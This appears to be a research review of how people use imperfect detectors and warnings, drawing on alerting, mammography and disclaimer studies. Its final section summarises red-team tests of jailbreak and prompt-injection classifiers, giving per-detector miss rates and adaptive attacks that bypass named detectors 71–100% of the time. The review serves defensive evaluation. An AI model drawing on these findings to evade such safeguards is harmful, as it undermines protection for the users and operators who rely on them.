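Misses sometimes appear to be the worse error. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots monitored nearby air traffic while flying. Alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved the pilots' accuracy and flying, even though the pilots complied with them less, while alerts prone to misses appeared to harm performance. Designers therefore can't assume that reducing false alarms will always help if it means more misses. Whether it helps may depend on how quickly a user can check and dismiss an alarm.

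In one driving study, false alarms took away the benefit of warnings that were usually right. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed short dashcam clips to young drivers, who had to react as soon as they saw a hazard. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every clip contained a hazard, and three beeps sounded for 80% of them. Drivers reacted faster when they heard the beeps, even if the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began.

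In the second experiment, with 48 different drivers, half of the clips contained no hazard and the beeps could be false alarms. The warnings were right on 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other, which is no better than chance. Neither group reacted to hazards faster or more accurately than with no warnings. The 50% group was right to ignore its warnings, but the 80% group passed up useful information. Song and Wolfe point out that their drivers were already right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and that hazards were less common in the second experiment. The false alarms may therefore not fully explain the result.

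### Is there a minimum useful reliability?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) gathered results from 20 studies, compared how well people did with and without an aid in each, and plotted the difference against the aid's reliability. The line through the points crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. They also found that reliability mattered more under a heavy workload, presumably because busy people rely on an aid even when it is poor.

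The figure became a rule of thumb, but it is quite uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis more rigorously on 12 studies. They estimated 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no dependable relationship between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false alarm rate or the predictive value of its alarms.

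Rein and colleagues also found a more basic problem when they applied the figure to a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Whether the same performance passed the threshold depended on how they counted the times the tool gave no warning. It passed easily when they gave it credit for not warning about a large number of aircraft pairs that were never going to meet, but without that credit it fell below the bottom of the confidence interval.

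The difficulty is worse for detectors of attacks on AI systems, because almost everything they scan is harmless. In the earlier example of Claude Code's auto mode, with one dangerous action in 1,000, 99.6% of the classifier's outputs are correct, which is far above any proposed threshold, but most of its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be correct 99.9% of the time. In most of the laboratory studies, the event to detect was common, often occurring in half of all trials, so their percentages do not apply to these detectors.

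A single threshold also does not account for how well people perform without help. To examine this, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Alone, their performance was equivalent to about 81% correct, assuming their two kinds of error were evenly balanced. Half then worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time and half with one right 70% of the time. In each half, some students saw after every decision whether they had been right.

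With the weaker aid, the students dropped to the equivalent of about 79%, whether or not they saw their results. They used the aid even though they had practised with it for 80 trials with feedback and rated their trust in it below their confidence in themselves. With the stronger aid, they reached about 84% without feedback, not significantly better than working alone, and 89% with feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people feel they ought to take some notice of an assistant they have been given and also contribute something themselves, whether or not either improves the result.

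Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students classify shapes with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. The 50% aid slowed them down, and the 82% aid made them no faster. The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones.

| Study | People | Aid's reliability | Compared with working alone |
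|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and Meyer, stronger aid | 40 | 90% | Better with feedback, no clear difference without |
| Skitka | 80 | 88% | Better overall, worse on events the aid got wrong |
| Patton and colleagues | 126 | 87% | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues, stronger aid | 36 | 82% | No clear difference in speed |
| Song and Wolfe, stronger warning | 48 in two groups | 80% | No clear difference |
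| Wiczorek and Meyer, weaker aid | 40 | 70% | Worse |
| Dixon and colleagues, two faulty aids | 32 in four groups | 60% | Worse on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, weaker aid | 36 | 50% | Slower |
| Song and Wolfe, weaker warning | 48 in two groups | 50% | No clear difference |

The results generally follow the trend that Wickens and Dixon described, and no aid at 70% or below helped anyone. Between 80% and 90%, the result depended on the task, the feedback and how well people could manage alone. The largest improvement was in the ship task, where the aid was far better than its users. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend pairing people with an aid only if each can detect something that the other can't, and otherwise giving the job to whichever is better. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a weak detector's value depends mostly on whether it catches what its users would miss.

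In most of these studies, the researchers assigned the aids at random or had each participant use every version, so they can be fairly sure that the aid caused the difference. They can be much less sure how large the difference would be in other settings, because the participants were mostly students who had learned the task that day, worked for about an hour and risked only a smaller bonus. None of them was supervising an AI agent, unlike the 1,053 testers in a study by Anthropic.

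### Breast screening

Radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, have worked with imperfect detectors for longer than almost anyone. In 1998, US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system, software that marks suspicious spots on the images. The radiologist is supposed to read the images without help, then look at the marks and decide whether anything needs a second look. If radiologists kept to this procedure, the software could increase the number of cancers they found but never reduce it.

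Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which installed computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, the hit rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, too large an increase to put down to chance, and biopsies became about 20% more common. The number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings rose only from 4.15 to 4.20.

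This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so the facilities that bought the software may have differed from the rest, and other things may have changed at the same time. The radiologists were also new to the marks and might have learned to dismiss the false ones with time.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) used later and larger data, comparing about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009. The software no longer increased false alarms, but it still brought no benefit. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings either way.

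The most worrying result concerned 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Their odds of catching a given cancer were about half as high when they used it, though the confidence interval was wide, running from a reduction of about 70% to almost none. Because the radiologists were compared with themselves, the result can't be explained by worse readers happening to have the software. Differences between the clinics or patients could still explain it, and this study had no random assignment either. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second look can only help.

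In a laboratory study, *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, along with output from detection software. The cases were chosen so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without the software. The readers with the software caught fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Perhaps readers who noticed something doubtful dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal.

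Experts in a study like this know they are being observed and that no patient is waiting for the answer, so they may take more or less care than usual. Half of the cases contained cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in real screening, and the software failed far more often than it would in a clinic. The two groups also consisted of different people, tested in separate studies. The experiment shows that a missing mark can mislead an expert, but not how often this happens in practice.

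Averages can also hide harm to some readers' performance. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an earlier British study in which 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. The software had made no significant difference on average. The reanalysis found that with it, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones.

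The analysis covered only six readers and 15 difficult cancers, and the researchers call it exploratory. But the pattern fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which the most careful reviewers had the least room to relax. In a team of AI security reviewers, a weak scanner may harm the best reviewers' performance most, and a test that reports only the team's average would not show this.

Experience offers some protection against plainly wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced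 were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of those cases. But Dratsch and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so they could not tell how many of these errors the radiologists would have made anyway, or whether the AI would have been a net benefit. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which may also have led the radiologists to trust it too much, although a new tool can easily start that way in real use.

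### Stronger AI and better trials

An imperfect detector can still work in breast screening. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, tested whether the older software could replace one of them. Of the 227 cancers diagnosed among women whose mammograms were read both ways, two readers caught 199 and one reader with the software caught 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. The software had shown no clear benefit when American clinics added it to a radiologist's work, but it could apparently replace a second reader with slightly more false alarms.

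More recent AI has done better. The largest randomised trial, MASAI, assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the riskiest mammograms and one read the rest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. The AI group had almost the same rate of false alarms and needed 44% fewer readings.

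Readers can find more cancers at screening and still miss as many dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with the AI was no worse, and it did. The hit rate was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it.

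A German study shows a way of using AI that reduces the opportunity for automation bias. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening*, followed about 463,000 women and 119 radiologists. The software labelled clearly normal mammograms in advance, which could encourage radiologists to hurry over them. But for the most suspicious ones it had a "safety net", which showed a warning and asked for another look only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and their recall rate was no higher with it. However, they chose when to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from which mammograms they read with it.

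MASAI's random assignment makes its result the most trustworthy in this record, but the trial tested a whole arrangement. It showed that the arrangement did no worse overall, but not whether readers looked less carefully at mammograms that the AI had scored as low risk. The AI was also much better than the software of the 1990s, and it directed second readers to where they would be most useful instead of only adding marks to everyone's work. Even so, the researchers needed about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up to learn what the system had missed. Few companies that run a scanner on their AI agents keep a comparable record of the attacks it missed.

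## Experiments on telling users that a detector errs

Skitka gave all her aided students the same warning, but other researchers have tested reliability statements by giving different users different information about the same detector.

### Error rates or predictive values

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three kinds of figure that a maker might publish about a detector's reliability. Sixty university students controlled a simulated swarm of drones. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and reported whether any of four photographs from the drones showed a person, who counted as a threat. They could not see the crosshair and the photographs at the same time, and switching between them took half a second. A detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Each trial lasted ten seconds and was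 worth up to ten points for tracking and five for detection.

Every student completed 50 trials with each of two versions of the detector, and 15 of each 50 contained a threat. The weaker version caught 13 of the 15 threats and raised false alarms on 11 of the 35 harmless trials. The stronger one caught 14 and raised four false alarms. One group learned the overall share of outputs that were correct, another the predictive values of alarms and silences, and the third the hit rate and the correct rejection rate (the share of harmless cases left unflagged). Du and colleagues had the students practise calculating their group's figures from an example until they got them right, and kept the figures on the screen throughout.

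| What the group learned | Figures for the weaker version | Silences left unchecked (weaker, stronger) | Points per trial (weaker, stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share correct | 74% | 47%, 80% | 10.58, 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 54% of alarms correct, 92% of silences correct | 84%, 91% | 10.97, 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38%, 60% | 9.93, 11.38 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied on the detector when it gave no alert far more than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. This last group also scored lower than both other groups. These effects are large by the usual conventions. The test statistics imply a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor explains once other measured factors are set aside) of about 0.28 for reliance and 0.18 for the total score.

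The extra points came from tracking. The three groups detected threats about equally well and did not differ significantly in compliance or in how much they said they trusted the detector. The predictive values therefore saved students some unnecessary checks but did not help them find more threats. Every group received some figure, so the experiment cannot show whether hit rates are worse than no information.

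Du and colleagues say the best reliance rate is close to the predictive value of silence, so a student whose detector's silences are 92% correct should leave about 92% of them unchecked. This is doubtful, because a student cannot tell which silences are wrong. With the weaker detector, checking a silent trial would reveal a threat about one time in 13 and earn at most five points, or less than 0.4 points on average. If looking away from the crosshair lost a student more than that, the best policy was never to check. If a missed threat had lost them 100 points, the best policy would have been to check every time. The experiment rewarded people for checking less, and it does not show whether telling them the predictive values would make them check more when a miss is heavily penalized.

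### Why people convert hit rates badly

A detector's hit rate is the chance that it sounds an alarm when there is a threat, but a user who hears an alarm needs to know the chance that there is a threat. Du and colleagues offer three reasons why people struggle to work out the second chance from the first. They may not know the base rate of threats, they may ignore it even if they do, and they may confuse the two chances because both seem to describe the detector's accuracy.

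The researchers did not disclose the base rate, so the students in the hit-rate group had to estimate it. They also seem to have confused the two kinds of chance. A student who mistook the weaker detector's correct rejection rate (69%) for the share of its silences that were correct (92%) would have trusted silence too little, which would explain why this group left only 38% of silences unchecked.

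Counts may be easier to use than percentages. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with natural frequencies, such as "13 of 15 threats", but the students in their own study saw only probabilities. A statement that gave the number of threats, alarms and misses in 1,000 typical cases would include the base rate, and readers could see how many alarms were false without any conversion.

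When attacks are rare, nearly all the texts a detector doesn't flag are harmless, whatever its hit rate. Publishing that share, the negative predictive value, could therefore persuade users to stop checking. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is less likely to mislead them in this way. A maker can state either figure only for an assumed base rate of attacks, because customers face different amounts of hostile text.

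Previous experiments, as Du and colleagues summarise them, also favour telling people predictive values over hit rates, though not uniformly. Bagheri and Jamieson told people an automated monitor's approximate hit rate and saw no benefit compared with uninformed participants in an earlier study. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told half of their participants how likely an alert from a combat identification device was to be correct, which had a positive effect on trust and reliance. In a study by Fletcher and colleagues, however, displaying the likelihood that a sonar signal was a real target did not help people tell targets from noise.

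### More trust without better detection

Disclosing a detector's errors can make people trust it more. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. A detector drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. At one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Its accuracy was 83% at both settings.

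Every participant used both settings, but only half were told the false alarm rate and that the system might detect more or fewer mines as a result. This half trusted the detector moderately more (partial eta squared = 0.06). Trust did not differ significantly between the two settings, which makes sense if people judge a detector by how often it is right overall.

The information affected behaviour in one respect. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the detector raised more alarms, while informed participants reported them about equally readily at both settings. But informed participants were no better at telling mines from other objects. After practice, participants were right on 81% or 82% of images with the detector and 84% without it, so their results did little to justify the extra trust.

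The disclosure itself may not have caused all of that trust. The script that Knocton and colleagues read to the informed group said that their commander had set the device's sensitivity, which could have suggested that the choice was competent. Taken literally, the script also overstated the false alarm rate. It gave 12% or 24% as the share of all trials with a false alarm, but these were shares of the images without a mine, so the true figures were half as large. Users could make the same mistake if a maker publishes a false alarm rate without saying what it is a percentage of.

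Explaining why a detector errs can also make users trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of military terrain, with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Telling students why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

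These results do not justify hiding the causes of errors, since people who were given no explanation abandoned aids that could have helped them. But explaining that a scanner matches wording and cannot judge intent may reassure users as well as warn them, because an error seems less alarming when its cause is known. The explanation is more useful if it lets users recognise likely errors.

### Showing the reasons for each piece of advice

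*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people use advice better when they can see how an aid arrived at it. The 193 participants each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles after weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Its recommendation was correct on 65% of missions for some participants and on 90% for others.

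All participants received a general statement about the aid's reliability. The 65% groups were told that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and that errors might be relatively common, and the 90% groups were told that it was highly reliable but not perfect. All were also told that the aid could overlook or miscalculate the effect of conditions such as a thunderstorm. Half of the participants then saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle, while the other half also saw which conditions it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

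When the recommended plan was right, participants with the detailed display both chose it and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those with the simpler display. Participants with the detailed display also decided faster. With the simpler display, people made worse use of good advice from the 65% aid than from the 90% aid. The detailed display removed this difference.

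Seeing the full calculation did not make participants better at rejecting bad advice. Those with the 90% aid rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they saw it and 67% when they did not. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with a highly reliable aid did not examine the details closely, even though the errors were visible. Participants with this aid accepted about a third of wrong recommendations despite being told that it was imperfect. Every participant in the experiment received that general statement, so the results cannot show what effect it had.

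The kind of detail a chatbot adds to its answers affects how much people rely on them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies. Readers can check an answer against its source, but a fluent explanation can make the answer seem complete.

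A detector could similarly highlight the words that triggered a flag, which would let the user dismiss a false alarm quickly. Like Skitka's remedies, this does little about misses, because nothing is highlighted when the detector fails to flag a text.

### Standing disclaimers on chatbots

A standing disclaimer is a fixed sentence that appears with every answer, whether or not that answer is likely to be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one in an online experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers showed good and bad advice equally often. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, as the model might not know the full context.

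Without the disclaimer, participants who disagreed with the model on the logic questions switched to its answer 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the disclaimer, these rates were 71% and 44%. The ratio of the two rates, which would be 1 if people followed good and bad advice equally often, rose from 1.17 to 1.62. Two more elaborate measures, highlighting the words the model was unsure of and leaving out its final answer, did not significantly improve this ratio.

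The disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratio in the bean task or on the accuracy of final answers in either task. The improvement on the logic questions was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues tested three measures on two tasks, so it may be due to chance. Participants also had to answer each question themselves before seeing the advice, which would have made them think about it in a way that many chatbot users don't.

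A plainer warning had no visible effect on medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

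The students were already ignoring most of the advice, so the warning could not reduce their reliance much further. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from roughly halving the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than doubling them. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial could not measure whether the warning helped students reject wrong answers in particular.

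There is weaker evidence that readers can take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people about short passages of advice, some with disclaimers. One respondent said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. The disclaimer's position and prominence did not significantly affect how much influence people said it had. However, people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 from those who saw one in bold type, so these ratings reveal little about the effect of real disclaimers.

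Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people handle a chatbot's false statements and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific information looked more effective. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues that they describe, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most studies record the user's final decision but not whether the user became suspicious or checked anything. If a warning led users to check more but they still missed the error, most of these experiments would not detect the extra checking.

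This evidence suggests that a statement such as "misses instructions written in languages other than English", if it is true of the detector, should help more than "may make mistakes", because users would know which texts to read with care. Attackers would also learn what to try, a risk that does not arise when a chatbot's maker warns users about its arithmetic.

### Choosing a system when its quality is hidden

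A reliability statement can also help a buyer choose a product. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market in which 330 people made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

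Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label for each. The label was only partly informative, because a third of the bad systems also had a high score. People who compare detectors by their test results face a similar problem. For example, a buyer who saw only DeBERTa's hit rate on texts from familiar sources would expect too much of it.

Although the labels gave incomplete information, participants who had them avoided bad systems more often. For every ten decisions, they earned the equivalent of about 1.2 extra correct answers when three systems in ten were bad and 0.8 when six were, but there was no significant gain when nine were. The labels did not significantly change how often people used an AI.

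Full information did not lead people to rely on the systems optimally either. When nine of the ten systems were bad but participants could identify the good one with certainty, they handed over only 57.7% of decisions, although people usually get only 50% to 60% of such tasks right alone. This lost each participant about 147 points, roughly the value of five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident or wanted to keep control. Participants underused a system that disclosed high accuracy, so accurate figures can lead people to check too much as well as too little.

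### What people infer from a missing warning

Detectors usually attach no label to the texts they pass, and people may treat the missing label as a judgement too. The best-known evidence comes from a study of false news, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), which tested the effect of attaching warnings to only some false headlines. Its two online experiments showed a total of 6,739 Americans true and false headlines in the style of Facebook posts, according to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*. When some false headlines had warnings, people considered the false headlines without warnings more accurate than they would have otherwise.

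Part of this inference is sound. If 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers have tagged ten of those, 40 of the 90 untagged headlines are false, so the chance that an untagged headline is false falls from 50% to 44%. The error is to treat an unchecked headline as if it had been checked and found true. Pennycook and colleagues consider the problem serious because false stories are much easier to produce than to debunk, so most will never be tagged.

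The inference is more justified for a detector, because it scans every text, so any unflagged text has passed. But many bad texts pass too. In the earlier example of DeBERTa at a 5% false alarm rate, with 1% of texts bad, not being flagged lowers the chance that a text is bad only from 1% to about 0.5%. A user who was already 99% sure that a text was safe can't become much surer, so a survey of beliefs might find almost no implied truth effect. The harm would appear in her behaviour, if she stopped reading texts she used to read.

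The effect should also depend on whether users see the flags. Readers in the headline experiments saw tagged and untagged stories side by side. Users whose agent blocks suspicious pages in the background, or whose scanner sends its warnings only to the model, may never see a flag and so have less reason to notice that one is missing. They could still rely on the detector because they know it is installed. A tool that displays flags prominently among many unmarked results more closely matches the experiments.

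Studies of detectors provide more direct evidence than studies of headlines. Both the students in Skitka's study and the British readers of mammograms did worse than unaided people on cases their software had failed to mark. The missing alarm may have drawn their attention away from the evidence as well as changing what they believed about it, so the implied truth effect is probably only part of the explanation.

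The remedy that worked for headlines is hard to apply to detectors. Engineers Ireland reports that the problem disappeared when the researchers also put "Verified" tags on true stories, because an untagged story was then clearly one that nobody had checked. A fact-checker can investigate a story and confirm it, but a scanner can confirm only that a text lacks the patterns it looks for. If it marked every such text "safe", it would state the mistaken inference as fact. A maker could reserve a "reviewed" mark for texts that a person had read and label the rest "scanned only", though none of these experiments tested such labels on a detector.

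### Which statements changed behaviour

The table compares what each kind of statement did to people's behaviour and to the trust they reported.

| Statement | Change in behaviour | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values instead of hit rates (Du and colleagues) | Fewer checks after silence and better tracking, same detection | No clear change |
| False alarm rate (Knocton and colleagues) | Steadier standard for reporting mines, same detection | Higher |
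| Why the aid might err (Dzindolet and colleagues) | More reliance | Higher, even when unwarranted |
| Full calculation for each recommendation (Gegoff and colleagues) | Better use of good advice, no better rejection of bad advice | No clear change |
| Standing disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Better choice of when to follow advice in one task of two | No clear change in rated accuracy |
| Accuracy labels on rival systems (Erlei and colleagues) | Better choice of system, same amount of use | Not measured |

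Participants' stated trust poorly predicted their behaviour. The experiment by Du and colleagues found the largest change in reliance, but trust did not clearly change. In the mine experiment, trust rose but detection did not improve. Makers who survey users about their confidence in a detector will therefore learn little about whether those users still check its work.

It is unknown how quickly these effects fade. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer, as people do with frequent false alarms, and think it may work best for new or occasional users. But their participants saw it only four times, in a session of typically about ten minutes. The medical students saw their warning with three cases. Du's students worked through 100 trials and Gegoff's participants through 120, but the published results are averages over whole sessions, so they do not show whether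 the effect weakened. None of these experiments followed people for days or weeks.

The effect of telling users that a detector errs may well fade outside the laboratory. Du's students saw their figure on every trial, and Bo's disclaimer came with every piece of advice. A security scanner's reliability statement is often on a documentation page that users read once, if at all, before months of work in which the scanner rarely raises an alarm.

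## Adversarial tests of jailbreak and prompt-injection classifiers

The error rates in a reliability statement come from a test, and they depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to beat the detector. The simplest test measures how well a detector recognises a fixed set of known attacks. It is easy to repeat, but the detector's developers may have trained it on the same attacks. A harder test uses new attacks that the testers write themselves. It measures whether the detector can generalise, but the result depends on which attacks the testers think of. In an adaptive test, a person or program tries an attack, sees the response and revises the attack, often many times. This measures the effort needed to get past the detector, so the result means little unless the testers report the attacker's access and budget.

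Results for a single product can vary widely between tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports tests of prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own free detector of prompt injections. On three academic datasets not used in its design, its pattern rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones. One extra component had a perfect score on a test set made for the project but flagged none of 30 attacks in newly generated business documents. Another caught 19 of 20 attacks as first written, but none of the 20 after an attacker who knew its design revised them. The last two tests are small, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate their own product's failures.

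A large set of attacks can lack variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two programs that generate injections. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection. New attacks then succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection in as many as 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers attribute this partly to the programs repeatedly rewording a few successful attacks. A detector could score well on such a collection by recognising only those few attacks and their rewordings.

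### Familiar attacks and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten free guardrail models, which are detectors that screen a chatbot's input or output, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. In his summary, the models detected 54% to 91% of the public prompts and 3% to 50% of the new ones. His detailed results, which cover nine of the models, give ranges of 51% to 91% and 24% to 51%. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the best model on the public prompts, had the largest drop, from 91% on those to 34% on the new ones.

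These detailed figures are accuracy rates, so they also count harmless prompts correctly let through. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A model that never flagged anything would therefore have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Young also reports separate results for harmful and harmless prompts, which allow a rough correction. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so its decline is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to fall from 51% to 25%, but it was poor on both sets, catching somewhere between 19% and 27% of the harmful prompts in each.

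The new prompts are also few, and Young wrote them in styles that he expected to succeed. Some are arguably not attacks. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and a detector may well be right to let it through. The results on older material are harder to excuse, since the models missed an average of 46% of jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. Two of the models answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% and 14% of their responses.

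Other detectors have done much better on jailbreaks of this kind. In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 such prompts from the web and eight other kinds of jailbreak. Meta's PromptGuard flagged all 1,000 web prompts, and the best of the larger models missed fewer than 1% of them. But PromptGuard missed at least 94% of the prompts from five of the other eight kinds. A filter based on perplexity, the measure in NVIDIA's rule, missed 62% of the prompts from one of the nine kinds and all the prompts from the rest.

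Wang and colleagues also counted how often an attack passed the detector and drew a harmful answer from Meta's Llama 3 model. Averaged over the nine attack methods, the success rate was 24% with no detector and 14% with the most effective one. One method, which adapts over several turns of a conversation, succeeded 91% of the time with no detector and at least 85% of the time with every detector but one, which reduced the rate to 64%.

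The false alarm rates would be a serious problem for a public chatbot. The highest was 22% on 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, and 8% on 805 ordinary instructions. Detectors that checked the model's answer along with the request raised fewer false alarms than versions that checked only the request, but they could run only after the model had answered. Most detectors added less than half a second of delay. The one that reduced successful attacks the most was among the slowest and used the most memory. Wang and colleagues found no detector that was best on security, speed and usability together.

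### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

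Four of the 12 were detectors, which the researchers tested with an AI agent doing simulated office and travel tasks. A program tried to make the agent carry out an attacker's goal in 80 different scenarios. After each attempt, the program received the agent's output and the detector's score and verdict (flagged or not). It could make up to 800 queries per scenario and needed only one to succeed. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is a standard injection included in the test environment, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

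| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (later version) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The detectors slowed the program down. Where it succeeded, it typically needed 21 to 46 queries instead of 13, which is still little work for software.

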